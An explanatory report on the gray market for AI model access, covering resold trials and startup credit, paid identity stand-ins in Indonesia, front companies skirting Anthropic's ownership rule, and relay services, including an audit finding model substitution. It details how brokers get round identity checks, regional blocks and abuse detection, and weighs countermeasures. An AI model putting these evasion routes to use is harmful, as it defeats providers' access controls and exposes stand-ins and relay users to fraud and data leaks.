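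Smaller companies that build on other firms' models can suffer more. Lenhard writes that resellers also draw on accounts at consumer applications, and on support chatbots that will answer almost anything. The application's owner must pay the model provider for the tokens resellers use, so it loses cash rather than spare capacity.

Okta also studied an AI video company with a free trial. Its logs for June 2023 to July 2026 contained more than 105,000 sign-up attempts, probably by bots, from 251 internet addresses. Okta doesn't report how many succeeded. Some buyers lost money. One forum seller charged $40 for an account and falsely claimed that its trial would turn into a paid membership.

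### Start-up credit and its brokers

Start-up credit is much larger, and the companies that receive it are often real. According to Okta, Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in cloud credit, and Anthropic offers between $25,000 and $100,000. A start-up that receives $100,000 but can use only $60,000 before the credit expires would gain from selling the other $40,000 at almost any price.

Brokers now buy and resell such leftovers. Lenhard (2026) investigated these brokers in *Who Are the Token Brokers?* after start-up founders told him about the offers they were receiving. He contacted one broker, who claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day. The broker offered access through its own relay, without handing over the provider's keys.

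Lenhard also found marketplaces where sellers listed credit for OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud services at 30% to 80% off. He submitted a listing for $210,000 of credit to one site, which hadn't approved it when he published. Other sites advertise a flat 40% discount and attribute it to bulk purchases. Lenhard doubts this, because in his experience only a provider's largest customers could get such a discount. He suspects these sites get their supply in other ways, but calls this a hunch.

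Credit on these marketplaces sells for 20% to 70% of list price, which makes it much more expensive than access from split memberships. Relays that charge a tenth of list price can't be supplied by this credit unless they buy it for far less than the advertised rates.

Okta found a service with fewer than 1,000 users that may have been reselling start-up credit. It sold cheap access to Claude and claimed that the credit paid for it. An example on the service's website carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud platform, but Okta's own test of the service didn't return one, so the main evidence for the claim is the seller's own statement.

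The company that granted the credit bears the loss. It probably expects some credit to go unused, but a broker finds buyers who will use it. A start-up that sells OpenAI credit also risks losing its account. Okta says only that reselling Anthropic's start-up credit would "presumably" break the terms.

Some buyers may not know any of this. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* points out that many sellers have professional-looking websites. One discount site Lenhard visited offered a data processing agreement for customers worried about European privacy law.

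### Discounts and fraudulent payment

Student and corporate discounts lower S. If a reseller could buy the $200 plan in the first example at half price, its break-even price would fall from 10% to 5%. Qian lists educational and corporate discounts among the sources of cheap access but gives no prices or volumes. Resellers may have little opportunity to use such discounts for Claude, because Anthropic has no standing discount on individual plans, though eligible non-profits pay less for its Team and Enterprise plans.

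When someone resells discounted access, the provider loses the money it gave up to help a student or charity. The school or company that holds the account may also lose it, because unapproved resale breaks terms such as Anthropic's for schools. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes discount abuse, split plans and pooled free credit as tactics that may be technically legal. They can be legal even when they break a contract.

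Some resellers pay with stolen cards or reverse a payment after using the tokens. This is fraud as well as a breach of terms, and the cardholder, the bank or the provider bears the loss.

### The size of the trade

The evidence on prices is much better than on volume. Qian relied on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, which are good sources for how resellers work but can't show how much of the resold access comes from each kind of supply. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude. That count came from one occupant, and the building is in a district full of technology companies.

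DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* has since repeated a South Korean newspaper's claim of a much larger number, tens of thousands of such businesses in China, but it doesn't identify who counted them.

Lenhard roughly estimates that sellers are offering tens of millions in credits across the sites and forums he looked at. He works for a company that sells protection against this kind of fraud, so he has some interest in a high estimate. A listing also may not lead to a sale, and a seller can post the same credit in several places. Okta has a commercial interest too, but its user counts came from the services' own systems. Those counts are the firmest figures available, though they cover only two small sellers.

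### Invitation codes

An invitation code is a voucher for a place in a queue. The provider gives away fewer codes than people want, usually because it has too little computing capacity or wants to test the product on a small group. Some recipients care little about their codes, while other people would pay for one. Suppose a provider issues 1,000 codes, and exactly 1,000 people would pay at least $50 for one. If everyone can trade freely, the codes will sell for about $50, although the provider charged nothing.

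When Manus, an AI agent, opened by invitation in March 2025, people with invitation codes resold them. The same thing happened that autumn with Sora, OpenAI's video app. Buyers were mainly paying to skip the queue, so a code loses that value once the provider lets everyone in. Sellers therefore have reason to sell quickly.

Unlike resold subscriptions, resold invitation codes cost the provider little revenue, because it meant to admit someone for free anyway. The people harmed are those still in the queue, who lose places to people who can pay. Buyers also take a risk, because they can't test a single-use code without using it up, and a dishonest seller can sell the same code twice. A buyer who opens an account in her own name doesn't break a rule against account sharing, but the sale itself may break the terms of the invitation.

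A provider can stop the resale of a code by making it work only for a name or verified email address that the provider has on file. The recipient can then sell only the account created with it. This works well when the provider chooses whom to invite, but less well when members can nominate friends, because a member can take a stranger's money and then enter that stranger's name. The provider could limit nominations or hold members responsible for the people they invite, though few people would want to be responsible for a casual acquaintance.

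Named invitations also have drawbacks. The provider must collect names before anyone has used the product, and people who change their email address or share a family account may be unable to redeem their invitations. A strict identity check seems excessive for a video app, where a resold code does little harm, but it is much easier to justify for a restricted cyber model, where the wrong user could do far more damage.

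### Plans and credits that are harder to resell

Many providers could make resale less profitable by starting with smaller trials, because creating an account costs a reseller the same however little credit it comes with. If a reseller spends $2 on each account and sells the credit at a tenth of list price, any credit below $20 loses money. An honest developer can test a simple chatbot with $20 of credit, but perhaps not a coding agent that works for hours, so smaller trials most hurt people who can't afford to pay for a longer test.

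Delayed credit provides the full amount in stages. Amazon's offer already works partly this way, since customers got a second $100 only after completing certain activities. A reseller has to keep every account open longer and may lose some before the larger payment arrives. A student who wants to finish a big project in one weekend also has to wait.

Making credit non-transferable would not stop resale, because a broker can sell use of the credit by forwarding other people's requests to a start-up's account. The restriction would burden honest customers little. A start-up that shuts down couldn't pass on its remaining credit, but most customers would never need to.

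Providers could also replace free credit with a discount on metered use. If a provider gives a start-up $10,000 in credit, the start-up can sell what it doesn't need for almost nothing and still gain. If the provider instead takes 50% off the first $20,000 of usage, the subsidy is the same, but every dollar of usage costs the start-up 50 cents, so reselling it at a tenth of list price would lose money. The discount would be less useful to start-ups with no cash, which are often the ones that such programmes are meant to help.

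Okta recommends stronger logins at registration, preferably passkeys, which replace a password with a credential tied to a person's device. It says it has not yet seen a passkey used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells this technology, and fraudsters may not have needed passkeys while so many services accept weaker logins. Okta concedes that a determined person can still create an account, but expects passkeys to make bulk registration by bots too expensive. Passkeys could also put off honest newcomers who find the extra step confusing.

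It also recommends that providers replace permanent API keys with credentials that expire quickly, as Anthropic is doing for Defense Access. But a reseller who controls the account can keep requesting new credentials.

Each of these measures can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every reseller. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers*, which summarises Lenhard's advice, notes that these sellers depend on free or nearly free tokens, so extra friction can send them to an easier target. That helps the provider, but may only move the problem to a competitor with a more generous trial.

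Providers keep making generous offers because they also attract honest customers. Anthropic now includes monthly API credits with its Max, Ultra and Team plans. A subscriber who doesn't write software may have no use for the credits, which leaves them in much the same position as the start-up with credit about to expire.

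## Paid stand-ins and front companies

Cheap usage doesn't help someone the provider won't accept as a customer. If Anthropic asks a developer in Shanghai to prove his identity, his own identity documents will probably count against him. He could submit a forged document, which the provider may detect, or use the identity of an eligible person.

A paid stand-in is a real person whom a broker pays to register or verify an account that someone else will use. A front company serves the same purpose for an organisation, using a registration certificate instead of a person's face for verification. In both cases, the provider can examine the documents closely and still find nothing wrong.

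### Recruits in Indonesia

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published the most detailed report on stand-ins, by Cheng, a journalist in Hong Kong. It describes how brokers paid people in Indonesia, where Anthropic offers Claude, to open accounts in their own names for customers in China.

One recruit was a 24-year-old whom Cheng calls Victoria. In early November she saw a post on X offering work registering Claude accounts. The person who posted it added her to a group chat, where she received an email address and a payment card. She used them to open an account and buy a subscription. She dealt with the brokers only by text and never learned who would use the account. The job paid 16,000 rupiah, about $1. She put that at 3% of her monthly income, which implies she earns little more than $30 a month.

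Azwa, a university student, did one of these jobs and then began recruiting others. Each job a recruit finished paid 50,000 rupiah (about $3), with 30,000 going to the recruit and 20,000 to Azwa. She invited about 20 people. If each had finished one job, she would have made a little over $20.

Some of the cards given to recruits didn't work. Some recruits also had to pass a face check, and the job ended if it failed. Azwa described payment only for completed jobs, so recruits whose check failed presumably earned nothing. The broker probably lost little, since he could try the next person.

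Azwa couldn't say which business she was recruiting for, where it operated or who got the accounts. Bagong Suyanto, an Indonesian sociologist, told Cheng that people who do informal work often don't ask who is paying, especially when the sum is small. A recruit who did ask might not have got an answer, since most participants in the layered trade Qian describes never deal with each other directly.

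One group of Chinese sellers crossed Indonesia by motorcycle to look for recruits in person, and advertised the trip on Chinese social media. One of them told Cheng that the team wanted people to open and verify Claude accounts for customers in China. His profile linked to a shop that charged $20 for an identity check, on top of the monthly price of the account. At the rates Azwa described, the recruit and the recruiter would together get less than $3 of the $20, but no evidence links Azwa's jobs to this shop.

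Other sellers charged less. On 8 November the Indonesian website Siberaman counted 28 listings from 16 sellers who offered help with Claude's identity checks, and the cheapest in stock cost 65 yuan, about $10. One seller offered IDs from four countries but warned that Anthropic might ban the account straight after the check, with no refund.

When Anthropic introduced identity checks for Claude, some brokers already knew people who would pass such checks for pay. Cryptocurrency exchanges also have to identify their customers, and Cheng found that people have traded identities to get past those checks since at least 2019. By 2024, recruiters in Indonesian Facebook groups were offering less than $2 to verify an account at one exchange. A broker who now takes Claude orders told Cheng that mostly the same people overseas verify the Claude accounts. Some of his customers want one or two accounts,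 while relay operators order in batches and negotiate a bulk rate.

A similar trade may exist in Russia, where Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports that intermediaries charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles and recruit Tajik, Kyrgyz and Uzbek citizens as stand-ins, some of them on building sites. Demand grew after mass checks of Russian users' accounts began in October. The report relies on a single Telegram channel, so it is much weaker evidence than Cheng's interviews. It adds that passport checks also led to restrictions on some Russians who live abroad and pay for subscriptions. If so, some people who buy a stand-in's help may be eligible for their own account.

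### How strong the Indonesian evidence is

Cheng interviewed recruits, sellers and buyers, and compared the motorcyclists' pictures with real places. One shot in their video matched a river bend in East Java, and a photograph that a companion posted matched a restaurant in Bandar Lampung, on Sumatra. These matches are good evidence that the sellers travelled where they claimed to. They don't show that any villager completed a check, or that a customer in China used the resulting account.

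The group's own pictures don't settle this either. HK01 describes one showing several women sitting in a house with phones beside them, and reports that Siberaman and another Indonesian publication, Tirto, considered such photographs insufficient to prove a completed deal. Siberaman also found advertisements for verification on a second-hand marketplace, but couldn't confirm a sale or connect those sellers to the trip.

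Victoria and Azwa help fill this gap, because both say they completed jobs and got paid. But this is still the word of two people, and neither can say where the logins went. Cheng found no verifiable reviews from buyers of the group's accounts and no data on how long the accounts lasted. The evidence therefore supports the claim that brokers pay Indonesians to open Claude accounts, but not an estimate of how many have done so.

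### What the stand-ins risk

A stand-in's name stays on the account after the job is over. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis dan Jasa KYC Claude* (2026), an Indonesian blog post about the viral stories, points out that whatever the buyer does will lead back to the person who passed the check. If the recruiter set up the email address and password, the stand-in can't close the account or secure it. The recruiter may also keep copies of the ID card and selfie, which someone could try on other services. The post bases these warnings on how identity checks work and gives no example of a Claude stand-in who was harmed.

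The risk to the stand-in depends mostly on how the buyer uses the account. A programmer who wants help with code is unlikely to cause the stand-in much trouble. But if the buyer uses the account for fraud, an investigator who asks the provider for the account holder's name will get the stand-in's name, even though the stand-in earned $1 and has never met the buyer.

Anthropic requires consumers to follow its policy on supported regions when they use Claude. Because the stand-in accepted the contract, she is formally responsible when the buyer breaks that policy. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a stand-in who lends her identity to a stranger there may be unable to verify an account of her own.

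Singapore has had a similar problem outside AI. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enhanced Verification Measures by Carousell Under the E-Commerce Code* (2025) explains that Carousell, an online marketplace, had to check certain sellers against government records. Reported scams on the site were 36% lower in April to June 2025 than a year earlier. But police found that more scammers were taking over accounts that had already passed the check, and some had bought them on the black market. Mothership's *More scammers using Singpass-verified Carousell accounts, MHA may take further action* (2025) reported that the next steps could include blacklisting the national digital identities behind accounts that people had handed over to scammers.

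A blacklist would give people a good reason to refuse a broker's offer, but it would also punish those who didn't understand the offer, and it wouldn't punish the broker. Bhyllabus l'énigme argues against blaming villagers, for whom cash in hand may seem more real than a risk they can't yet see. It seems fairer to pursue the brokers, who know what the accounts are for.

### The 50% ownership rule

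Until September 2025, many Chinese companies didn't need a stand-in to use Claude. In June 2025, Qian wrote in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that Anthropic blocked access from within China but let Chinese subsidiaries in supported regions use Claude. A technology group in Shenzhen could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, describe it truthfully and become a customer. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were helping to get round controls and acquire American technology.

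Anthropic closed this gap on 4 September 2025 by barring organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from places where it doesn't sell. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the change could affect.

The word "includes" makes majority ownership one example of control, so a company below the threshold may still be ineligible. Anthropic also writes its regional policy into its contracts with businesses and applies it to those businesses' users.

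Several kinds of company are hard to classify:

- **Exactly 50%.** Suppose a Chinese carmaker and a German one each own half of a joint venture in Munich. The venture falls just short of "more than 50%". But if the Chinese side appoints the chief executive and has the casting vote on the board, it controls the venture, which is then probably ineligible. Anthropic might have to read the agreement between the two partners to find out.
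- **Several owners.** Two unrelated Chinese companies might each own 30% of a firm in Canada. Anthropic's wording refers to "companies" in the plural, so the natural reading is to add the stakes together and bar the firm, although neither owner controls it alone.
- **Control without a majority.** An investor with 30% of the shares may hold most of the votes, if its shares carry extra ones. The general ban on foreign control seems to cover this. It is less clear whether it covers a lender that can replace a company's managers but owns none of it, because the ban refers to ownership structures.
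- **Individual owners.** The 50% threshold counts companies. A Chinese citizen in Toronto who owns all of her start-up is not a company headquartered in China, so her stake doesn't count towards it.

Ownership through layers of companies causes a different problem, because there are at least two ways to count it. Suppose a company headquartered in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Ireland that wants to buy access to Claude. Independent investors own the rest of the Singapore and Irish companies.

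One method multiplies the stakes, which gives the Shenzhen company 60% of 60%, or 36%, of the Irish firm. This is the share of the firm's profits it would receive if both companies paid out all their profits to shareholders. By this method, the firm is below the threshold.

The other method follows control from one company to the next. The Shenzhen company owns a majority of the Singapore company, so it can decide how that company votes its whole 60% stake in the Irish firm. Under this method, the Irish firm is 60% owned from Shenzhen and can't be a customer.

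The two methods' results can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 40% of the Irish firm directly and 30% of the Singapore company, while a Canadian family owns the other 70%.

| Holdings of the Shenzhen company | Multiplying stakes | Following control |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the Singapore company, which owns 60% of the Irish firm | 36%, below the threshold | 60%, above it |
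| 40% of the Irish firm, plus 30% of the Singapore company, which owns the other 60% | 40% + 18% = 58%, above the threshold | 40%, below it |

Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method. Following control fits its stated purpose better. Anthropic worries about owners that a government can force to act for it, and such an owner would need votes more than a share of the profits. In the first case, the Shenzhen company could choose the Irish firm's board with only 36% of the economic interest. In the second, the Canadian family could outvote the Shenzhen company. But a lawyer at the first Irish firm might multiply the stakes and conclude in good faith that the firm was eligible. Anthropic could prevent this mistake by publishing a worked example.

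The rule also excludes companies that probably pose little danger. A games studio in London with a Chinese majority owner can't use Claude, even if the owner never looks at its work. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) confirms that the rule covers overseas operations. Anthropic argues that the laws binding the owner apply regardless of what the studio's staff want. That concern is reasonable for a large technology group but weaker for a company that makes puzzle games.

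### Companies set up to buy access

The ownership rule stops a subsidiary that tells the truth about its parent, so a barred buyer now has more reason to hide who is behind the company. The Information investigated China's resellers in October 2026. According to DT Next, which relayed a South Korean newspaper's account of that investigation, resellers have created shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States. These companies, which exist in law but do little or no business of their own, sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud service.

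DT Next doesn't report how many companies are involved or describe a particular contract. Its account is evidence that resellers use this route, but it doesn't show how much access they get through it.

A front company costs more to set up than a villager's account, but it can be worth much more to a reseller. One enterprise agreement can cover many users, and heavy use looks less odd from a business than from a single subscriber. But the reseller also loses more if the provider discovers the arrangement and ends the contract.

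Some front companies may not cross the 50% ownership threshold. If a reseller in Beijing personally owns all the shares, no company headquartered in China owns any of them, but he still breaks Anthropic's rules when he resells access without permission or serves customers in China. If a Chinese company is the real owner, it can pay a resident of the country where the front company is registered to hold the shares on its behalf. The company register will then list a local owner and no Chinese stake.

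### Who pays, who uses and who controls

Anthropic states on its help page that it uses verification data only to confirm who a customer is. By August 2026, it had widened the page to cover businesses as well as individuals. Confirming identity is enough to catch a forged passport, but not Victoria, who is the person her documents show, or a shell company with a genuine certificate. Verification may even make such accounts harder to catch, if the provider treats verified accounts as safer and watches them less closely.

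Providers could learn more by checking who pays. Victoria bought the subscription with a card from the group chat, so the name on the card may not have matched the name on her account. A mismatch can have an innocent explanation, since parents pay for students and employers pay for staff, but one card paying for several strangers' accounts would be harder to explain. A provider could also ask a new company for a bank account in its own name and some evidence of its business. A shell company whose only income comes from one firm in China would struggle to provide convincing evidence.

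The provider also needs to know who uses the account. It could repeat the face check at an unpredictable time, when the stand-in may be hundreds of miles away and out of touch with the buyer. This wouldn't always work. One of the sellers Cheng followed described the accounts as rentals that both the customer and the person who registered could use. A seller who stays in contact with the stand-in can pay her to pass a second check, though this makes each account more expensive, especially if the checks are frequent.

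The provider could compare a company's headcount with its usage. If a consultancy with five employees uses as much as 500 programmers would, it would be worth calling the company. But this comparison is becoming less reliable, because a small firm can now run many software agents at once.

The most useful question about a front company is who controls it. The provider can ask who the beneficial owner is, who can appoint directors, and whether anyone holds shares on another person's behalf, and it can ask again after the contract is signed. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, oblige the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. A front company can lie, but its answers then have to stay consistent with its payments and its use of the model, and a proven lie gives the provider grounds to end the contract. For an individual, the equivalent question is who controls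 the account's email address and recovery details, because a stand-in often doesn't control them.

These questions take time to answer and can be intrusive, so a provider would probably ask most of them only for enterprise agreements and restricted tiers.

Tom's Hardware, drawing on Qian's research, suggests that each new control has produced a matching market in evasion and hasn't reduced unauthorised access overall. The claim about evasion markets is well supported, since brokers began selling identity checks once Anthropic required them, but the effect on overall access is hard to establish because Qian didn't measure it before and after each control. Judging by the prices, checks seem to do at least some good, since a buyer who must pay $20 for one, and may lose the account the same day, is worse off than someone who could register alone for nothing. A professional who relies on Claude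 will probably still pay, but a casual user may well give up.

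## Relays between the user and the provider

A casual user who won't pay for a verified account can still buy a few dollars' worth of tokens from a relay. He doesn't need an approved ID or a foreign bank card, because the relay already has accounts and accepts the payment apps he uses. The provider's checks apply to whoever supplied the accounts.

### The layers of the market

The trade has four main layers: account suppliers, relay operators, secondary sellers and users.

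Account suppliers register accounts in bulk, collect free credit and hire stand-ins. Qian describes other specialists who support them, such as businesses that provide foreign phone numbers or payment cards, and engineers who study a provider's software to see how its abuse detection has changed. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also describes criminals who break into other people's accounts and sell access to them through relays.

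The relay operator keeps a pool of these accounts, replaces the ones that the provider closes, and charges customers to use them. Starting a relay takes little technical skill. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they studied ran on free, publicly available software. One service had more than 54 suppliers and labelled the origins of some as undisclosed. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university ran another, so not every operator is a professional reseller.

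Secondary sellers buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals, often on shopping sites. The users include students, professors, hobbyists and companies. Some users build the access into their own applications, whose customers may not know that a relay is involved.

The trade has become specialised enough to support its own advertising. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the public page of one popular relay program lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell access to models through relays, seven sell internet connections that appear to come from ordinary homes, and two sell accounts. Of the remaining two, one runs a delivery network built for relay traffic and the other resells image and video generation.

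Payment is easy for customers in China. Sixteen of the 17 services Zhang and colleagues identified accepted Alipay or WeChat. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40 of the 100 services it surveyed also accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency payments, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them.

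Relays are usually illegal in China too, because AI services there must register and pass a security assessment. Qian writes that most small relays skip both steps without punishment, but that the risk of punishment grows as the business does. This gives operators a reason to stay small, which may help explain why there are so many relays.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer in Chengdu wants Claude to fix a bug in her employer's payment software. She has bought a key from a secondary seller, and her coding agent sends its requests to a relay instead of Anthropic.

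1. The agent sends the relay her question, the relevant code and the key she bought.
2. The relay checks that she has credit left, chooses an account from its pool and forwards the request under that account's credentials.
3. Anthropic receives a request from what looks like an ordinary customer. It applies its safeguards, generates an answer and charges the account.
4. The relay deducts the cost from the programmer's balance and passes the answer back to her agent.

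| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Account supplier | The details used to register the account, and who bought it | The programmer or her request |
| Secondary seller | Her payment and contact details | Her code, unless the seller runs a relay of its own |
| Relay operator | Her question, her code, the answer and her internet address | Her name, if she dealt only with the seller |
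| Anthropic | The request it receives, the answer it sends, the account record and the relay's address | Who she is and where she is |
| Programmer | Her own question and the answer that reaches her | Which model answered, whose account paid, and what the relay kept |

Anthropic can still read what the relay sends. Code that names a bank in Chengdu, for example, is a strong clue to where the request came from. But the relay may send the user's next question through a different account, so one afternoon's work may look to Anthropic like several unrelated requests. MITRE notes that relays also spread traffic over several cloud platforms, which makes misuse harder to detect and block.

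The chain can be longer. If the secondary seller runs its own relay, the user's code passes through two sets of strangers' servers, and the second relay receives only the first relay's address, not the user's.

### Why closing one relay changes little

If Anthropic closed every account this relay held, the programmer's requests would start to fail, but the operator could buy more accounts from the suppliers, who would still have stock. If he gave up, the programmer's seller could buy from another relay, or she could choose one herself from the public lists that rank relays by current price and reliability.

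Qian argues that a new relay can be running within hours of a ban, because few participants own more than one or two links in the chain. That is plausible, but she doesn't measure how long recovery takes. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence of turnover. Four of the 17 services they studied had closed by the time they finished writing, but they don't know why or where the customers went.

Hosting companies and software developers can't easily stop the trade either. Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic, found relays on 457 hosting networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Programmers have made more than 8,000 copies of the most common relay program's code, and those copies would survive if the original disappeared.

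Account suppliers could be a weaker point than the relays. If a few suppliers serve hundreds of relays, losing one would disrupt access far more than losing a relay. Nobody has published a reliable count of suppliers, and the sponsors' list shows only the two that chose to advertise there.

### Counting relays

Team Cymru's scan produced the largest published count of relays. According to Markovic, the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days, and the total later passed 80,000. A longer search finds more servers, so the increase doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold in a few weeks. The later total may also include relays that had already closed.

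The scan could also have missed many relays, because it looked for familiar software. Two related programs ran on 10,809 (99%) of the first 10,867 relays. Most of the services Zhang and colleagues identified used different free software, and two of the three they tested closely used no such package.

Team Cymru also studied one cluster of relays hosted by a few companies in the United States. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays there. Over eight days in late August 2026, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

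Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4 gigabytes. If these relays were part of the same cluster, as seems likely, they sent Anthropic less than 1% of the data users had uploaded. The rest might have gone to other providers, to cloud companies that sell Claude, or through more relays.

The researchers could measure this traffic but couldn't read the prompts or answers. They thought the ratio of 58 bytes sent for each byte received could fit large-scale automated use, but they couldn't confirm distillation or any other specific abuse. Ordinary coding agents could produce a similar ratio, because they resend long stretches of code and earlier conversation with every request and often get back a short answer.

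Traffic volume can't show malice, and relays spread across 457 hosting networks could easily belong to thousands of unconnected operators. Cimpanu (2026), in *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network*, nevertheless describes a single network that masks malicious activity.

The number of users is also hard to estimate from the number of servers. Some Chinese developers have built private relays to keep their data away from strangers, so a relay may have only one user. The small reseller that Okta examined had 881 users. In the US cluster, about 13 addresses connected for every relay. 80,000 relays would serve 80,000 people at one user each, about a million at the cluster's rate, and about 70 million at 881 each.

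Addresses don't match people one to one either. An office can share one address, and a phone may use several in a day. One of the 4,000 addresses might belong to a secondary seller with hundreds of customers. A customer who keeps accounts at three relays in case one fails would be counted three times in any total based on the relays' records.

### The CISPA audit

A relay's customer can't see which model produced an answer. The best evidence on whether relays supply what they advertise comes from Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German information security research centre.

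The researchers found the 17 services by examining research code, starting with papers accepted in 2024 at ICLR and ACL, two large AI conferences. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used an undocumented relay service. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for other projects that called the same services. They added any new services those projects used, and repeated the search until they found no more.

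This search found the 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. It was a sensible way to find services that researchers rely on, but it would miss a relay that sells only to hobbyists on a shopping site. A relay's address in a paper's code doesn't prove that the published results came through it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the 17 services, which they call A, E and H. They chose these three because the projects using them had many citations and GitHub stars, they stayed open to the public throughout the study, and they all sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each service, or 24 endpoints in total, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service. Service E openly sold some degraded versions, so they chose the endpoints it labelled official.

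The audit included no Claude models, and none of the three services offered deep discounts. For GPT-5, A charged the official price, E charged 29% less and H charged 9% more. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about relays that sell Claude for a tenth of its list price, whose operators have more reason to cut corners.

The main test was LLMmap, a fingerprint check that sends a model questions chosen to bring out differences between models, compares the answers with those of 60 known models, and picks the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but less closely than usual.

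The 11 failures weren't all of one kind:

| What the answers most resembled | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small model with published weights | 4 | Sold as GPT-5, matched GLM-4-9B |
| An older or weaker model from the same developer | 3 | Sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner, matched DeepSeek-Chat |
| A newer or larger model from the same developer | 4 | Sold as GPT-5-mini, matched GPT-5 |

Cheating is an unlikely explanation for the four cases in which the customer seemed to get a better model than she paid for. The test may have failed to distinguish two closely related models, or the relay may have used whatever model it had available.

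To measure the fingerprint check's error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a different one. The check wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with the advertised model and missed 5% of the swaps. With a 3% false-positive rate, about one of 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would fail, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures. But the trial covered only three kinds of swap, and the check may do worse on others.

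A statistical test also checked whether a relay's answers could plausibly have come from the official model, and found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. Service E did much better than the others, with differences in 7 of 22 comparisons, against 19 for A and 14 for H.

### Different answers and different models

Zhang and colleagues distinguish divergence from substitution. An endpoint diverges when its answers differ measurably from the official model's, whatever the reason. They treat an endpoint as showing evidence of substitution only if its fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they say the match supports substitution but does not prove it. They don't claim to know what the operators intended.

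In the audit, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three relays. Its fingerprint was correct at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the genuine model but turned off or sharply reduced its step-by-step reasoning to save money, which a fingerprint check wouldn't detect.

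The three relays also agreed with the official API on nearly the same share of the questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. They may have bought from the same supplier or used the same cost-saving setting, but the audit didn't establish the cause. The collapse was specific to this model. With GPT-5-mini, the relays answered between 989 and 1,017 of the 1,273 medical questions correctly in the first run, compared with 1,005 for the official API.

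The evidence of substitution is stronger for GPT-4o-mini at service H. The endpoint's fingerprint matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with published weights, and its score on a hard mathematics competition fell sharply. When tested directly, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% on the mathematics, against 14% for the real GPT-4o-mini, but came within two percentage points of it on a set of science questions. A customer who tried only the science questions would probably not have noticed a swap.

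The case is weaker for GPT-5 at services A and E. The test matched both endpoints to GLM-4-9B, another small model, but their mathematics scores were only 2 to 8 percentage points below those of the official GPT-5. A model that small shouldn't come so close. GLM-4-9B was also a poor match, though the closest on the list, so the endpoints may have been running a model that the test didn't include.

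The researchers tested three of the 17 services and explicitly declined to extend their results to the other 14. Qian wrongly reports that they audited all 17 and found widespread model swapping. Her example of swapping, the medical result, is a bad one because it comes from a model that passed the identity check.

### A different model, and a larger bill

Even so, a relay's customers have good reason to doubt what they are getting, and paying more may not help. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, and concluded that users can't protect themselves by choosing an expensive service. With only 24 endpoints, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but nothing in their data suggests that price is a useful guide.

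If a relay serves the wrong model, it can invalidate a researcher's study. When the auditors used a known method of tricking models into harmful answers, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the relays' versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used one of these relays would have reported that Google's model was safer than it was.

The customer can't easily check the bill. Qian writes that relays sometimes use more tokens than necessary. Some operators may do this on purpose, but it also happens when a relay switches accounts. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account, and switching loses that discount.

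Suppose 90% of the text a coding agent sends is repeated, and the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for repeated text. An official customer then pays 19% of the full price for input. A relay that advertises 85% off charges 15% of the full price, but if it doesn't apply the discount for repeated text, its customer saves only about a fifth compared with buying from the provider.

Several services now display badges claiming that they have passed a model check, and some websites offer to test relays. A pass is some evidence of which model the relay served on the day of the test, but the operator can change the model later. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the official API where possible. Researchers who can't should test a relay before using it, repeat a few of the checks daily or every few thousand requests, and name the service in their paper.

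### Logged prompts

A relay operator can read and keep everything that passes through the relay, which has to handle each request to forward it. Markovic reports that the latest version of the most common relay program includes a feature for auditing prompts. When a user runs a coding agent through the relay, that traffic may include a company's unreleased software and the passwords written into it.

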